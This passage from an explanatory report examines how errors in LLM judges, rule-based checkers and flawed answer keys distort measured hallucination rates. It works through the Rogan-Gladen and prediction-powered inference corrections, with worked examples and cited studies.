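Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because judges that miss the same errors outvote the few that catch them. Jain and colleagues did better with a rule that rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges mark it invalid. This rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while correctly accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

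GPT-5.4 caught 88% of false answers in one study, while the judges in the other caught less than a quarter, but the studies differed in both their models and their tasks. Valjakka and colleagues gave their judges a stored answer to compare with, whereas a judge of code feedback has to work out for itself what is wrong with the program and whether the suggested fix would help. The 25% figure is therefore more relevant to evaluations in which the judge has no answer key and has to find the error unaided, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate for fact-checking.

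*Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that judges are better at confirming right answers than at catching wrong ones. One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. The paper reports that this helps a great deal when the judge's answer is correct. When that answer is wrong, the method backfires because the judge marks down correct answers that don't match its own.

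### Errors that are hard to detect

How often a checker misses errors also depends on the form they take. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained versions of a small model on financial text and looked for invented figures in its summaries of company reports. One version inserted "USD 3.3 billion" into 37% of its outputs, whatever the source. The checker was a set of text-matching rules, not an LLM judge, and it looked for three kinds of fabrication. Li and Liu validated it on a sample that two people had also labelled:

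| Kind of fabrication | Example | Fabrications caught | Specificity | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 87 of 88 (99%) | 87% | 0.88 |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 39 of 73 (53%) | 96% | 0.66 |
| Implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 19 of 35 (54%) | 88% | 0.45 |

The checker almost never missed an amount with a currency symbol or code, but it missed nearly half of the other two kinds, which the human annotators also found harder. Li and Liu computed the checker's error rates only on outputs where the two annotators agreed, which excluded 8, 24 and 40 outputs respectively. The excluded outputs are likely the difficult ones, so the checker probably performs worse than the table suggests.

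These misses produced a misleading result in the main experiment. For sources that contained no absolute amounts, the checker reported that every model had a 0% rate of inventing amounts without a currency. But 32 of the 34 such fabrications it missed in the validation sample came from sources of this kind, so the 0% rate reflects the checker's failure to detect them.

False alarms distorted the results for implied quantities. The checker flagged 17.9% of the original model's summaries and 3.8% of those from a version trained on financial language, which suggested that the training had helped. When Li and Liu inspected a sample of the flagged summaries, they found that the original model had mostly repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. They put its true error rate near zero, which means the checker had ranked the most faithful model last on this measure.

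### Checking long answers claim by claim

Claim-level checkers can fail in more ways than a judge with a short answer key, because they must split the answer into claims, find the right evidence and interpret it correctly. When Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, they reported that its estimate of the share of supported claims in AI-written biographies came within two percentage points of the human figure. That is good evidence about the overall rate, but a rate can look accurate because false alarms and misses cancel out, as they did for BERTScore.

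In a 2024 validation of SAFE, the search-based procedure designed for LongFact, Wei and colleagues found that SAFE and human crowdworkers agreed on 72% of about 16,000 individual claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If every label that the two agreed on was correct, SAFE mislabeled roughly 7% of claims, and the crowdworkers about three times as many. The true error rates are probably higher, since both may have made some of the same mistakes.

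Newer checkers mostly aim to be more efficient. *EAVer* describes VeriFastScore, which searches for evidence on many sentences at once and uses one specially trained model to extract and verify the claims together. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. When FaStFact does search, it reads longer passages from the documents it finds, which should make its verdicts more accurate because the short snippets in search results often lack the decisive detail. Skipping searches is riskier because it lets through false claims that the model is confident about, as in *EAVer*.

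Some recent evidence suggests that search improves on unaided judgement. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on pairs of long factual answers. GPT-4o agreed with the correct labels 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with another. Adding a fact-checking agent improved every judge's results, and the agents agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that people tire and run short of time, and cites earlier work in which an assertive tone changed how many errors readers noticed. Comparing two answers is a different task from labelling each claim, though, so these percentages can't be converted into sensitivity and specificity.

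Despite these uncertainties, researchers often treat a checker's verdicts as correct when they test something else. *IUQ*, which measures how uncertain a model is about each claim it makes, has GPT-4o check the claims against Wikipedia passages and uses its verdicts as the correct labels. If GPT-4o rejects a true claim, a method that was confident in that claim looks overconfident.

### When the key is wrong

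The judges discussed so far worked with keys that were presumably right in most cases. But audits have found faults in 3% to 30% of test items, so it also matters whether a judge follows a wrong key or overrules it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the answer keys for four question sets with wrong ones. For each question, they wrote one response that matched the original key and one that matched the wrong key, then told 13 judges to grade both against the wrong key. A judge that followed this instruction would pass the false response and reject the true one, so "accuracy" in this experiment means following the key rather than getting the facts right.

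GPT-4o often failed to follow the answer key when judging answers. On a set of science questions, its accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% when they were replaced with wrong answers drawn at random from the same set. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, but a version that reasons before answering lost only 14. Lee, Hwang and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges because neither larger models nor more detailed prompts reliably removed it. The GPT-5 results suggest that the problem is much less serious in newer models.

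The random replacements were often absurd. One new key to a question about the best goalkeeper named someone who had never played football. Real errors in answer keys tend to be more believable. The researchers also tried believable replacements, such as Jens Lehmann for Gianluigi Buffon. With these, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

The judges' most serious failure was rejecting responses that matched the wrong key. Overruling the key this way can catch a falsehood that the key would have let through, but not when the judge makes the same mistake as the key. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the key, the judge followed it about as reliably as it followed the original key.

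A judge that follows the answer key is easier to use for measuring a hallucination rate, even though it reproduces every error in the key. Testers can recheck a sample of the key to estimate how many errors it contains, then rescore the answers after correcting the key. If the judge overrules the key on an unknown share of questions, auditing the key no longer shows how many verdicts are wrong.

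## How far do these errors move a hallucination rate?

The effect depends mainly on how often the model is wrong. When false claims are rare, even a good checker can produce a rate several times too high, because nearly all the claims it checks are true and it wrongly flags some of them as false. The same checker produces a rate that is too low when false claims are common.

### From the true rate to the apparent rate

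A checker flags the false claims it catches and the true claims it mistakes for false. Let *p* be the true rate. The false claims it catches are a share of all claims equal to its sensitivity times *p*. True claims make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the checker wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two gives:

apparent rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

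If 1% of a model's claims are false, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 correctly flags 0.85% of all claims and wrongly flags another 2.97%, so the apparent hallucination rate is 3.8%. If 5% are false, the apparent rate is 7.1%.

The apparent rate is exactly right when false alarms and misses are equally numerous. Misses are a share (1 − sensitivity) × *p* of all claims, and setting that equal to the share of false alarms gives the cancellation point:

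*p*\* = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For this checker, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true hallucination rate is 0.03 / 0.18, or 16.7%. The apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above it, because there are more misses.

| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Apparent rate |
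|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| 16.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 2.1% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 1.5% | 44.0% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for accuracy scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge in their example correctly identifies 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, so its errors cancel out when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

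This explains why a checker can estimate the error rate accurately on one set of answers and poorly on another. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt almost matched the annotator's overall rate of 45%. Its sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 89% put its cancellation point at 44%, so its errors nearly cancelled out on those answers. If it had the same error rates when checking a model that was wrong only 2% of the time, it would flag 12.5% of that model's answers.

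At low rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Suppose the true rate is 1% and someone improves the first checker so that it catches every false claim. The apparent rate moves slightly further from the true rate, from 3.8% to 4.0%, because the misses had been offsetting a few of the false alarms. Raising the specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 instead would lower the apparent rate to 1.8%.

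### Comparing two models

Many testers care less about the rate itself than about which model has the lower one. If a checker has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, subtracting one apparent rate from the other gives:

apparent difference = Youden index × true difference

The checker above has a Youden index of 0.82, so a 4-point gap between true rates of 1% and 5% appears as a gap of 3.3 points. The ratio shrinks much more. The second model makes five times as many false claims as the first, but its apparent rate is less than twice as high (7.1% against 3.8%), because false alarms add nearly 3 points to both rates. Relative improvements also shrink. If a developer cut the true rate from 3% to 2%, a reduction of one third, the apparent rate would fall from 5.5% to 4.6%, a reduction of 15%.

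The models stay in the same order as long as the Youden index is above zero. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about comparing two versions of a product, and adds that the difference can change sign if the judge's accuracy differs between the versions.

Sampling error can also hide the true order of two models, and an imperfect checker makes this more likely because it shrinks the measured difference and adds noise. A tester with a perfect checker needs about 3,800 independent claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. With the imperfect checker, the tester needs about 11,200.

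Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that because judge errors shrink the measured differences between models, testers should choose judges by the Youden index or by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which ranks judges identically. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 85%, and judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 92%. B has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but A preserves more of any real difference between models because its Youden index is higher (0.61 against 0.49).

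That advice is sound for comparisons but not for estimating the rate itself. Judge A would flag 19.6% of the responses as breaking the rule, and B would flag 11.6%, which is much closer to the truth. A's extra false alarms also add noise, so at this violation rate A would need almost as many responses as B to detect a given small difference. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time and plain accuracy 68%. But they drew the judges' error rates at random from 0% to 100%, so many of these judges were worse than any a tester would seriously consider.

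### When the key is wrong

Errors in an answer key need a separate calculation, because a false answer rarely matches a wrong key. Suppose the key has the wrong year for a battle. A model that gives the right year loses the mark, but so does a model that gives some other wrong year. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, and the model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly whether or not the key is right, then:

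share marked wrong = *w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*)

If 3% of the keys are wrong and a model answers 98% of questions correctly, its measured error rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.9%, while its true error rate is 2%. About three fifths of the answers marked wrong are correct.

In the terms used for checkers, a key like this has a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 97%. There are hardly any misses to offset the false alarms, so the errors never cancel and the measured rate is nearly always too high. On the other hand, differences between models shrink by only 3%. How much the wrong keys matter depends on how good the model is:

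| True error rate | Marked wrong | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

The calculation changes when there are few possible answers. On a true-or-false question, a wrong answer always matches a wrong key. With four options, it matches a third of the time by chance, and more often if the key contains a popular mistake. Even so, wrong keys mostly count against models on multiple-choice tests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 5,984 of the MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues had rechecked. Judging by how models scored, the 374 faulty questions seemed much harder than the rest, with an average difficulty of 1.86 against −0.10 on a standard scale. One would expect this if models often answered the faulty questions correctly but were marked wrong.

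### Nearly solved tests

If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 97%, and a model can score higher only by repeating errors in the key. *TamilEOT* (2026) calculates this ceiling for a test of whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a measured accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labeller's mistakes. The ceiling is uncertain because it rests on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, and three of that listener's labels turned out to be wrong. The best model scores 86%, so the ceiling does not yet limit it.

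Other tests are much closer to their ceilings. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when its scores approach the highest level observed and the top models can no longer be told apart statistically. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports results on 198 graduate-level science questions, which the company has stopped running on new models because the test is saturated. As of September 1, 2026, the top three models had scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions, so two errors in the answer key could account for it.

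*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. It argues that when the top models score within a point of one another, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to decide the ranking. Human reviewers changed the labels of 211 items. GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 of them, nearly all previously counted as mistakes, and lost credit for 5.

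Wrong keys can also give the worse model the higher score, if its mistakes match those in the key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 30 wrong keys. Model A answers 980 questions correctly, including those 30, and scores 95%. Model B answers 970 correctly, but 15 of its 30 mistakes match wrong keys. It gains 15 marks for those mistakes and loses 15 for its correct answers to the other questions with wrong keys, so it scores 97%. The formula above doesn't cover this case because it applies only when no wrong answer matches a wrong key.

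Such reversals are possible but not common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller corrected or removed wrong labels in two well-known image tests and found that the models' overall rankings stayed the same. But they warn that noisier labels can change a comparison. The image model NASNet, for example, can then beat ResNet-18 on the original labels and lose to it on the corrected ones.

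When models have nearly solved a test, errors in the test may explain many of the remaining failures, but not necessarily all of them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from fifteen older tests. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected the answer or dropped the question if it was faulty. On most of the tests, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the apparent failures.

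The rest were real errors, and some were surprisingly basic. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Developers could easily have overlooked such patterns among the larger number of bad questions.

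Vendrow and colleagues also found that in some tests, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the reported error rates of leading models. The models must therefore have matched the key on some faulty questions, perhaps by reading an ambiguous question the way its author did. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from a model's error rate would overcorrect in such cases.

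### Testing a checker against fallible labels

The calculations for checkers assume that each checker's sensitivity and specificity are known. Testers usually estimate both by comparing the checker's verdicts with human labels, and errors in those labels distort the estimates. Whether the estimates come out too high or too low depends on whether the checker and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes.

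*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example that applies directly to claims. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are false. The checker correctly classifies 80% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones, and the labeller correctly classifies 90% of each. The counts below show what a tester would see if the labels were perfect, if their errors were independent of the checker's, and if the checker always repeated their errors.

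| | Perfect labels | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled false | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Flagged, labelled true | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| Passed, labelled false | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Passed, labelled true | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Measured specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |

With independent errors, the labeller correctly labels 90 of the 100 false claims, and the checker flags 72 of those. But the labeller also calls 90 true claims false, and the checker flags only 18 of them. In total, the checker flags 90 of the 180 claims labelled false. Its sensitivity appears to be 50% because half of those claims are true, and it correctly passes most of the true ones.

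If the checker shares the labeller's errors, it flags all 90 true claims that the labeller wrongly calls false and passes all 10 false claims that the labeller wrongly calls true. Those 100 mistakes then count as successes. Foody considers a classifier no better than a coin toss, scored against a reference that is wrong 30% of the time. When the two share errors, the correlation between their verdicts can reach 0.65, although the classifier's correlation with the facts is zero.

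Independent errors distort measurements most when false claims are rare. If 1% of claims are false and the labels are 98% accurate, about two thirds of the claims labelled false are actually true. A perfect checker would pass all of those, so its measured sensitivity would be 33%.

In the classic medical example, described by Lim and colleagues, a test with perfect specificity appeared to have a specificity of 84% because the old test had missed patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) shows what happens to a similar comparison when the tests share errors. In its hypothetical example, 20% of patients have typhoid, and blood culture, the usual reference, detects half of them with no false alarms. A new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%.

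Of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill and culture detects 100 of them. If the tests err independently, the new test finds 80 of those 100, so its measured sensitivity is correct at 80%. But its measured specificity falls to 82% because it also finds 80 of the 100 ill patients that culture missed. If the new test instead tends to miss the same patients as culture, with a correlation of 0.4 among the ill, it finds 96 of the 100 that culture detected and 64 of the 100 that culture missed. Its measured sensitivity rises to 96%, although the test is no better. Its measured specificity is still too low, at 84%, so shared errors don't always inflate both measures.

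Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. They estimated that culture caught only 82% of infections, and that using it as the reference made every other test look worse than it was. Two of the rapid tests had an estimated sensitivity and specificity above 97%. These estimates come from a statistical model with its own assumptions, since nobody knew for certain which patients were infected.

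Flawed answer keys also affect the scores of AI fact-checkers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and judged that 117 of the labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 statements (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, the scores of all nine checkers rose by about 8 to 13 points out of 100. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check facts, gained the least and fell from second place to fifth.

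Some of that rise was built into the method. Seo and colleagues rechecked a label only if at least one of four LLMs disagreed with it and three LLM judges approved of the reasoning, so the corrections could only move labels towards an LLM's verdict. They left those four models out of the comparison, but the remaining ones may well give similar verdicts. AI judges often share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one automated judge made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three LLM judges repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if they had erred independently. Using one LLM's verdicts as the labels for evaluating another is therefore likely to inflate the second model's score.

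Shared errors can also come from the length of an answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong. The usual score is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Independent label errors pull the score towards 0.5. With the errors in Foody's example, a method with a true score of 0.90 would appear to score about 0.70.

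Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L tend to mark long answers wrong, and several hallucination detection methods tend to rate long answers as uncertain. Santilli and colleagues found that using answer length alone as the uncertainty score did well when the correctness labels came from word-overlap measures, but came last when they came from LLM judges. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise concludes that word-overlap labels have systematically exaggerated how well hallucination detectors work.

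The same uncertainty applies to the judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. The two annotators disagreed 9.7% of the time, which is roughly what would happen if each were independently wrong about 5% of the time. The best judge disagreed with the first annotator on about 12% of answers. If the judge's errors were also independent, its true error rate would be about 8%, but if it repeated all of the first annotator's mistakes, the rate would be 17%.

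## Can the rate be corrected once the checker's error rates are known?

A tester who knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity can use simple arithmetic to calculate the share of claims that are false from the share the checker flagged. In practice, testers must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of claims that both the checker and trusted people have labelled. Errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the model is rarely wrong, the corrected rate can be so uncertain that the tester would do better to ignore the checker and use only the human labels.

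### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the equation already used to get from the true rate *p* to the apparent rate. Collecting the terms that contain *p* turns that equation into:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + Youden index × *p*

The first term is the share of claims the checker would flag if every claim were true. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

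*p* = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / Youden index

The checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 has a Youden index of 0.82. If it flags 3.8% of a model's claims, the tester subtracts the 3% false-positive rate and divides the remaining 0.8% by 0.82, which gives a true rate of about 1%. If it flags 27.6%, the same steps give 30%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the formula for a failure rate, as this section does, and notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing. Lee and colleagues, in their work on reporting LLM-judge results, use the same formula to estimate accuracy. They treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

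If a tester applies the formula to the same claims that supplied the error rates, algebra guarantees that it returns the rate the human labels give, so the result doesn't show how well the correction works. Lee and colleagues therefore split the data when they tested the formula on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated GPT-4.1-mini's error rates on a random tenth of the votes, corrected its verdicts on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The raw win rates were off for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero.

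### How uncertain the corrected rate is

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one evaluation. The variance of the corrected rate has three sources. Let *n* be the number of claims that only the checker labels, and let *m*<sub>F</sub> and *m*<sub>T</sub> be the numbers of false and true claims in the calibration set. In the notation used here, the formula from Lee and colleagues is:

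variance = (A + B + C) / (Youden index)²

- A = apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate) / *n*, from the limited number of claims checked
- B = *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *m*<sub>F</sub>, from the estimate of sensitivity
- C = (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*<sub>T</sub>, from the estimate of specificity

When *p* is small, *p*² almost eliminates the second source, while (1 − *p*)² leaves the third nearly intact. Suppose the checker flags 382 of 10,000 claims. In the calibration set it catches 34 of 40 false claims (85%) and passes 194 of 200 true ones (97%). The corrected rate is again 1%, and each source alone would contribute this much to a 95% interval:

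| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 10,000 claims | ±0.5 points |
| Sensitivity | 40 false claims | ±0.1 points |
| Specificity | 200 true claims | ±2.9 points |
| All three together | | ±2.9 points |

The specificity estimate is based on only six false alarms in 200 claims, and small errors in it shift the corrected rate considerably. The corrected rate would be 2.2% if the true specificity were 0.98, and −0.2% if it were 0.96. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.60 would raise the corrected rate only to 1.4%. Running the checker on more claims wouldn't help much, because it would only reduce sampling error, which is already small.

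Differences between models are less fragile, because false alarms largely cancel out if the checker has the same error rates on both. Apparent rates of 3.8% and 7.1% become 1% and 5% after correction, a difference of 4.0 points. If the specificity were actually 0.95, the corrected rates would be −1.5% and 2.6%, but the difference would rise only to 4.1 points. The checker's error rates may not be the same for both models, which is a separate problem.

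The variance formula also breaks down when the calibration set happens to contain no errors. It would then treat the specificity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. Lee and colleagues use an interval devised by Lang and Reiczigel in 2014, which avoids this by adding a few imaginary observations:

1. Add about two flagged and two passed claims to the claims under test (1.92 of each for a 95% interval).
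2. Add one caught and one missed false claim to the calibration set, and one passed and one flagged true claim.
3. Recalculate the corrected rate and its variance from the adjusted counts.
4. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [*p* × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *m*<sub>F</sub> − (1 − *p*) × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*<sub>T</sub>].
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either side, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

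In the example, the adjusted specificity is 195/202 (96.5%), the adjusted sensitivity is 35/42 (83.3%), and the corrected rate falls to 0.5%. The shift lowers the interval's centre by another 0.1 percentage points. The interval would run from −2.8% to 3.5%, but a rate can't be negative, so the tester reports 0% to 3.5%.

Lee and colleagues checked this interval in simulations with 1,000 test items and either 200 or 500 calibration items. In their main case, the judge correctly labeled 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and the model's accuracy varied from 0% to 100%. The interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. On the Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were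 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Testers can narrow the interval by choosing how many true and false claims to put in the calibration set. For a checker with low error rates, the rule from Lee and colleagues becomes:

*m*<sub>F</sub> / *m*<sub>T</sub> ≈ apparent rate / (1 − apparent rate) × √[(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − specificity)]

They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten true and ten false claims, to get rough error rates for the formula. In the example, the ratio under the rule is about 9 false claims per 100 true ones, so 240 labels would cover roughly 20 false claims and 220 true ones.

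Nobody knows which claims are false until someone has labelled them. If 1% of claims are false, a tester would have to label about 2,000 random claims to find 20 false ones, and those labels would already give a good estimate of the hallucination rate. The tester could use false claims from another model instead, but this works only if the checker catches both models' errors equally often. Choosing flagged claims to label would be quicker still, but it overstates the checker's sensitivity unless the analysis allows for the unequal sampling.

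### Negative rates and the antibody surveys

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is negative whenever the checker flags a smaller share of claims than its estimated false-alarm rate. If the calibration set gives an estimated specificity of 97%, or a 3% false-alarm rate, and the checker flags only 2.5% of claims, the estimate is −0.6%. Even if nobody makes a mistake, about a quarter of evaluations would give a negative estimate by chance when the true rate is 1% and specificity is estimated from 200 true claims.

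Testers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable for a single figure if they also report the interval, because "0%" alone looks like evidence that the model never makes false claims. But if someone averages many corrected rates, such as one per topic, the average will be too high, because the negative estimates have been raised to zero while the estimates that are too high are unchanged. In this example, the average would be about 1.2% instead of 1%.

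Epidemiologists argued publicly over the same problem in April 2020, when Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for test errors, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the disease was far less deadly than it appeared.

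The test's specificity was estimated at 99.5%, because two of 401 blood samples known to have no antibodies tested positive. With that figure and without the weighting, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an infection rate of about 1.2%. But two false positives in 401 are also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, 3,330 people who had never been infected would be expected to produce about 60 positive results, more than the survey found. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, pointed out that the data therefore could not rule out an infection rate close to zero.

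The researchers later added more samples, bringing the total to 3,324, of which 16 were false positives. The point estimate of specificity hardly changed, but the upper limit on the false-positive rate fell to about 0.8%, which would explain only about half of the 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter replied that the samples came from several studies whose false-positive rates seemed to differ, so pooling them overstated the precision. The same objection is likely to apply when AI testers combine calibration sets from different sources.

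### When human labels alone do better

Suppose people have time to label 200 randomly chosen claims. They can use those labels to estimate the checker's error rates, or they can simply count how many of the claims are false. Lee and colleagues work out when the first option is more precise, assuming that the checker can label an unlimited number of further claims. For large calibration sets, the corrected rate has the lower variance when:

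*p* × (1 − *p*) ≥ [*p* × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity × (1 − specificity)] / (Youden index)²

For the checker in the example, this holds when the true rate is between about 5% and 80%. At 1%, the right side is 4.5 times as large as the left, so the correction needs about 4.5 times as many labels to be as precise as a simple count. People could estimate a 1% rate to within half a point by labeling about 1,500 random claims, without using the checker. The correction would need about 6,500 true claims just to estimate the specificity well enough.

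If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be the better method at even one true rate. At 90% each, it is better for true rates between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to check whether seven recent judges were accurate enough, and they report on their conference poster that none is yet. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The task also matters, since even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot test.

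A corrected rate can also have a larger average error than the uncorrected one, according to a 2003 analysis by Greiner cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). This happens near the cancellation point, where false alarms and misses offset each other. If 15% of claims are false, the example checker flags 15.3%, so the raw rate is almost right. Correcting it with error rates estimated from 200 random claims would raise the typical error from about 0.5 points to 1.9. The tester can't know that the raw rate is nearly right without some independent evidence about the true rate.

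A weak checker makes the corrected rate less reliable, because the formula divides by the checker's Youden index. In Fiedler's tests on multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large had an estimated Youden index of 0.09 when judging biology answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the apparent rate by about 11. The 95% interval for the index ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance. Fiedler advises testers in this position to treat every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

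### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen method discards useful information when the calibration set is a random sample. The share of false claims in that sample is already an estimate of the hallucination rate, but the method uses the labels only to estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample of claims, and the tester measures how far the checker's flagging rate on that sample is from the truth. The tester then removes that error from the apparent rate for the remaining claims:

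corrected rate = apparent rate − (false alarms − misses) / number of labelled claims

Suppose people label 200 random claims and find that two are false. The checker flags both, along with six true claims. It has overstated the rate in this sample by 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so an apparent rate of 3.8% corrects to 0.8%.

This basic version can still be less precise than a simple count, because it gives the checker full weight however poor the checker is. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

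corrected rate = share false in the labelled sample + λ × (apparent rate among the other claims − apparent rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 0 this is the simple count, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. A labelled sample with unusually many flagged claims probably also has unusually many false ones, so the adjustment lowers its count. The best λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts follow the truth. For the example checker, it is about 0.22 when 1% of claims are false and 0.85 when 30% are.

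The table compares the methods for that checker, using 200 randomly chosen labelled claims and 10,000 rated only by the checker. Each figure is the approximate half-width of a 95% interval.

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±6.4 points |
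| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.3 points | ±3.5 points |

At a true rate of 30%, all three corrections are much better than human labels alone. At 1%, only PPI++ beats them, and barely. (The figures for 1% are rough, because a sample of 200 would contain only about two false claims.)

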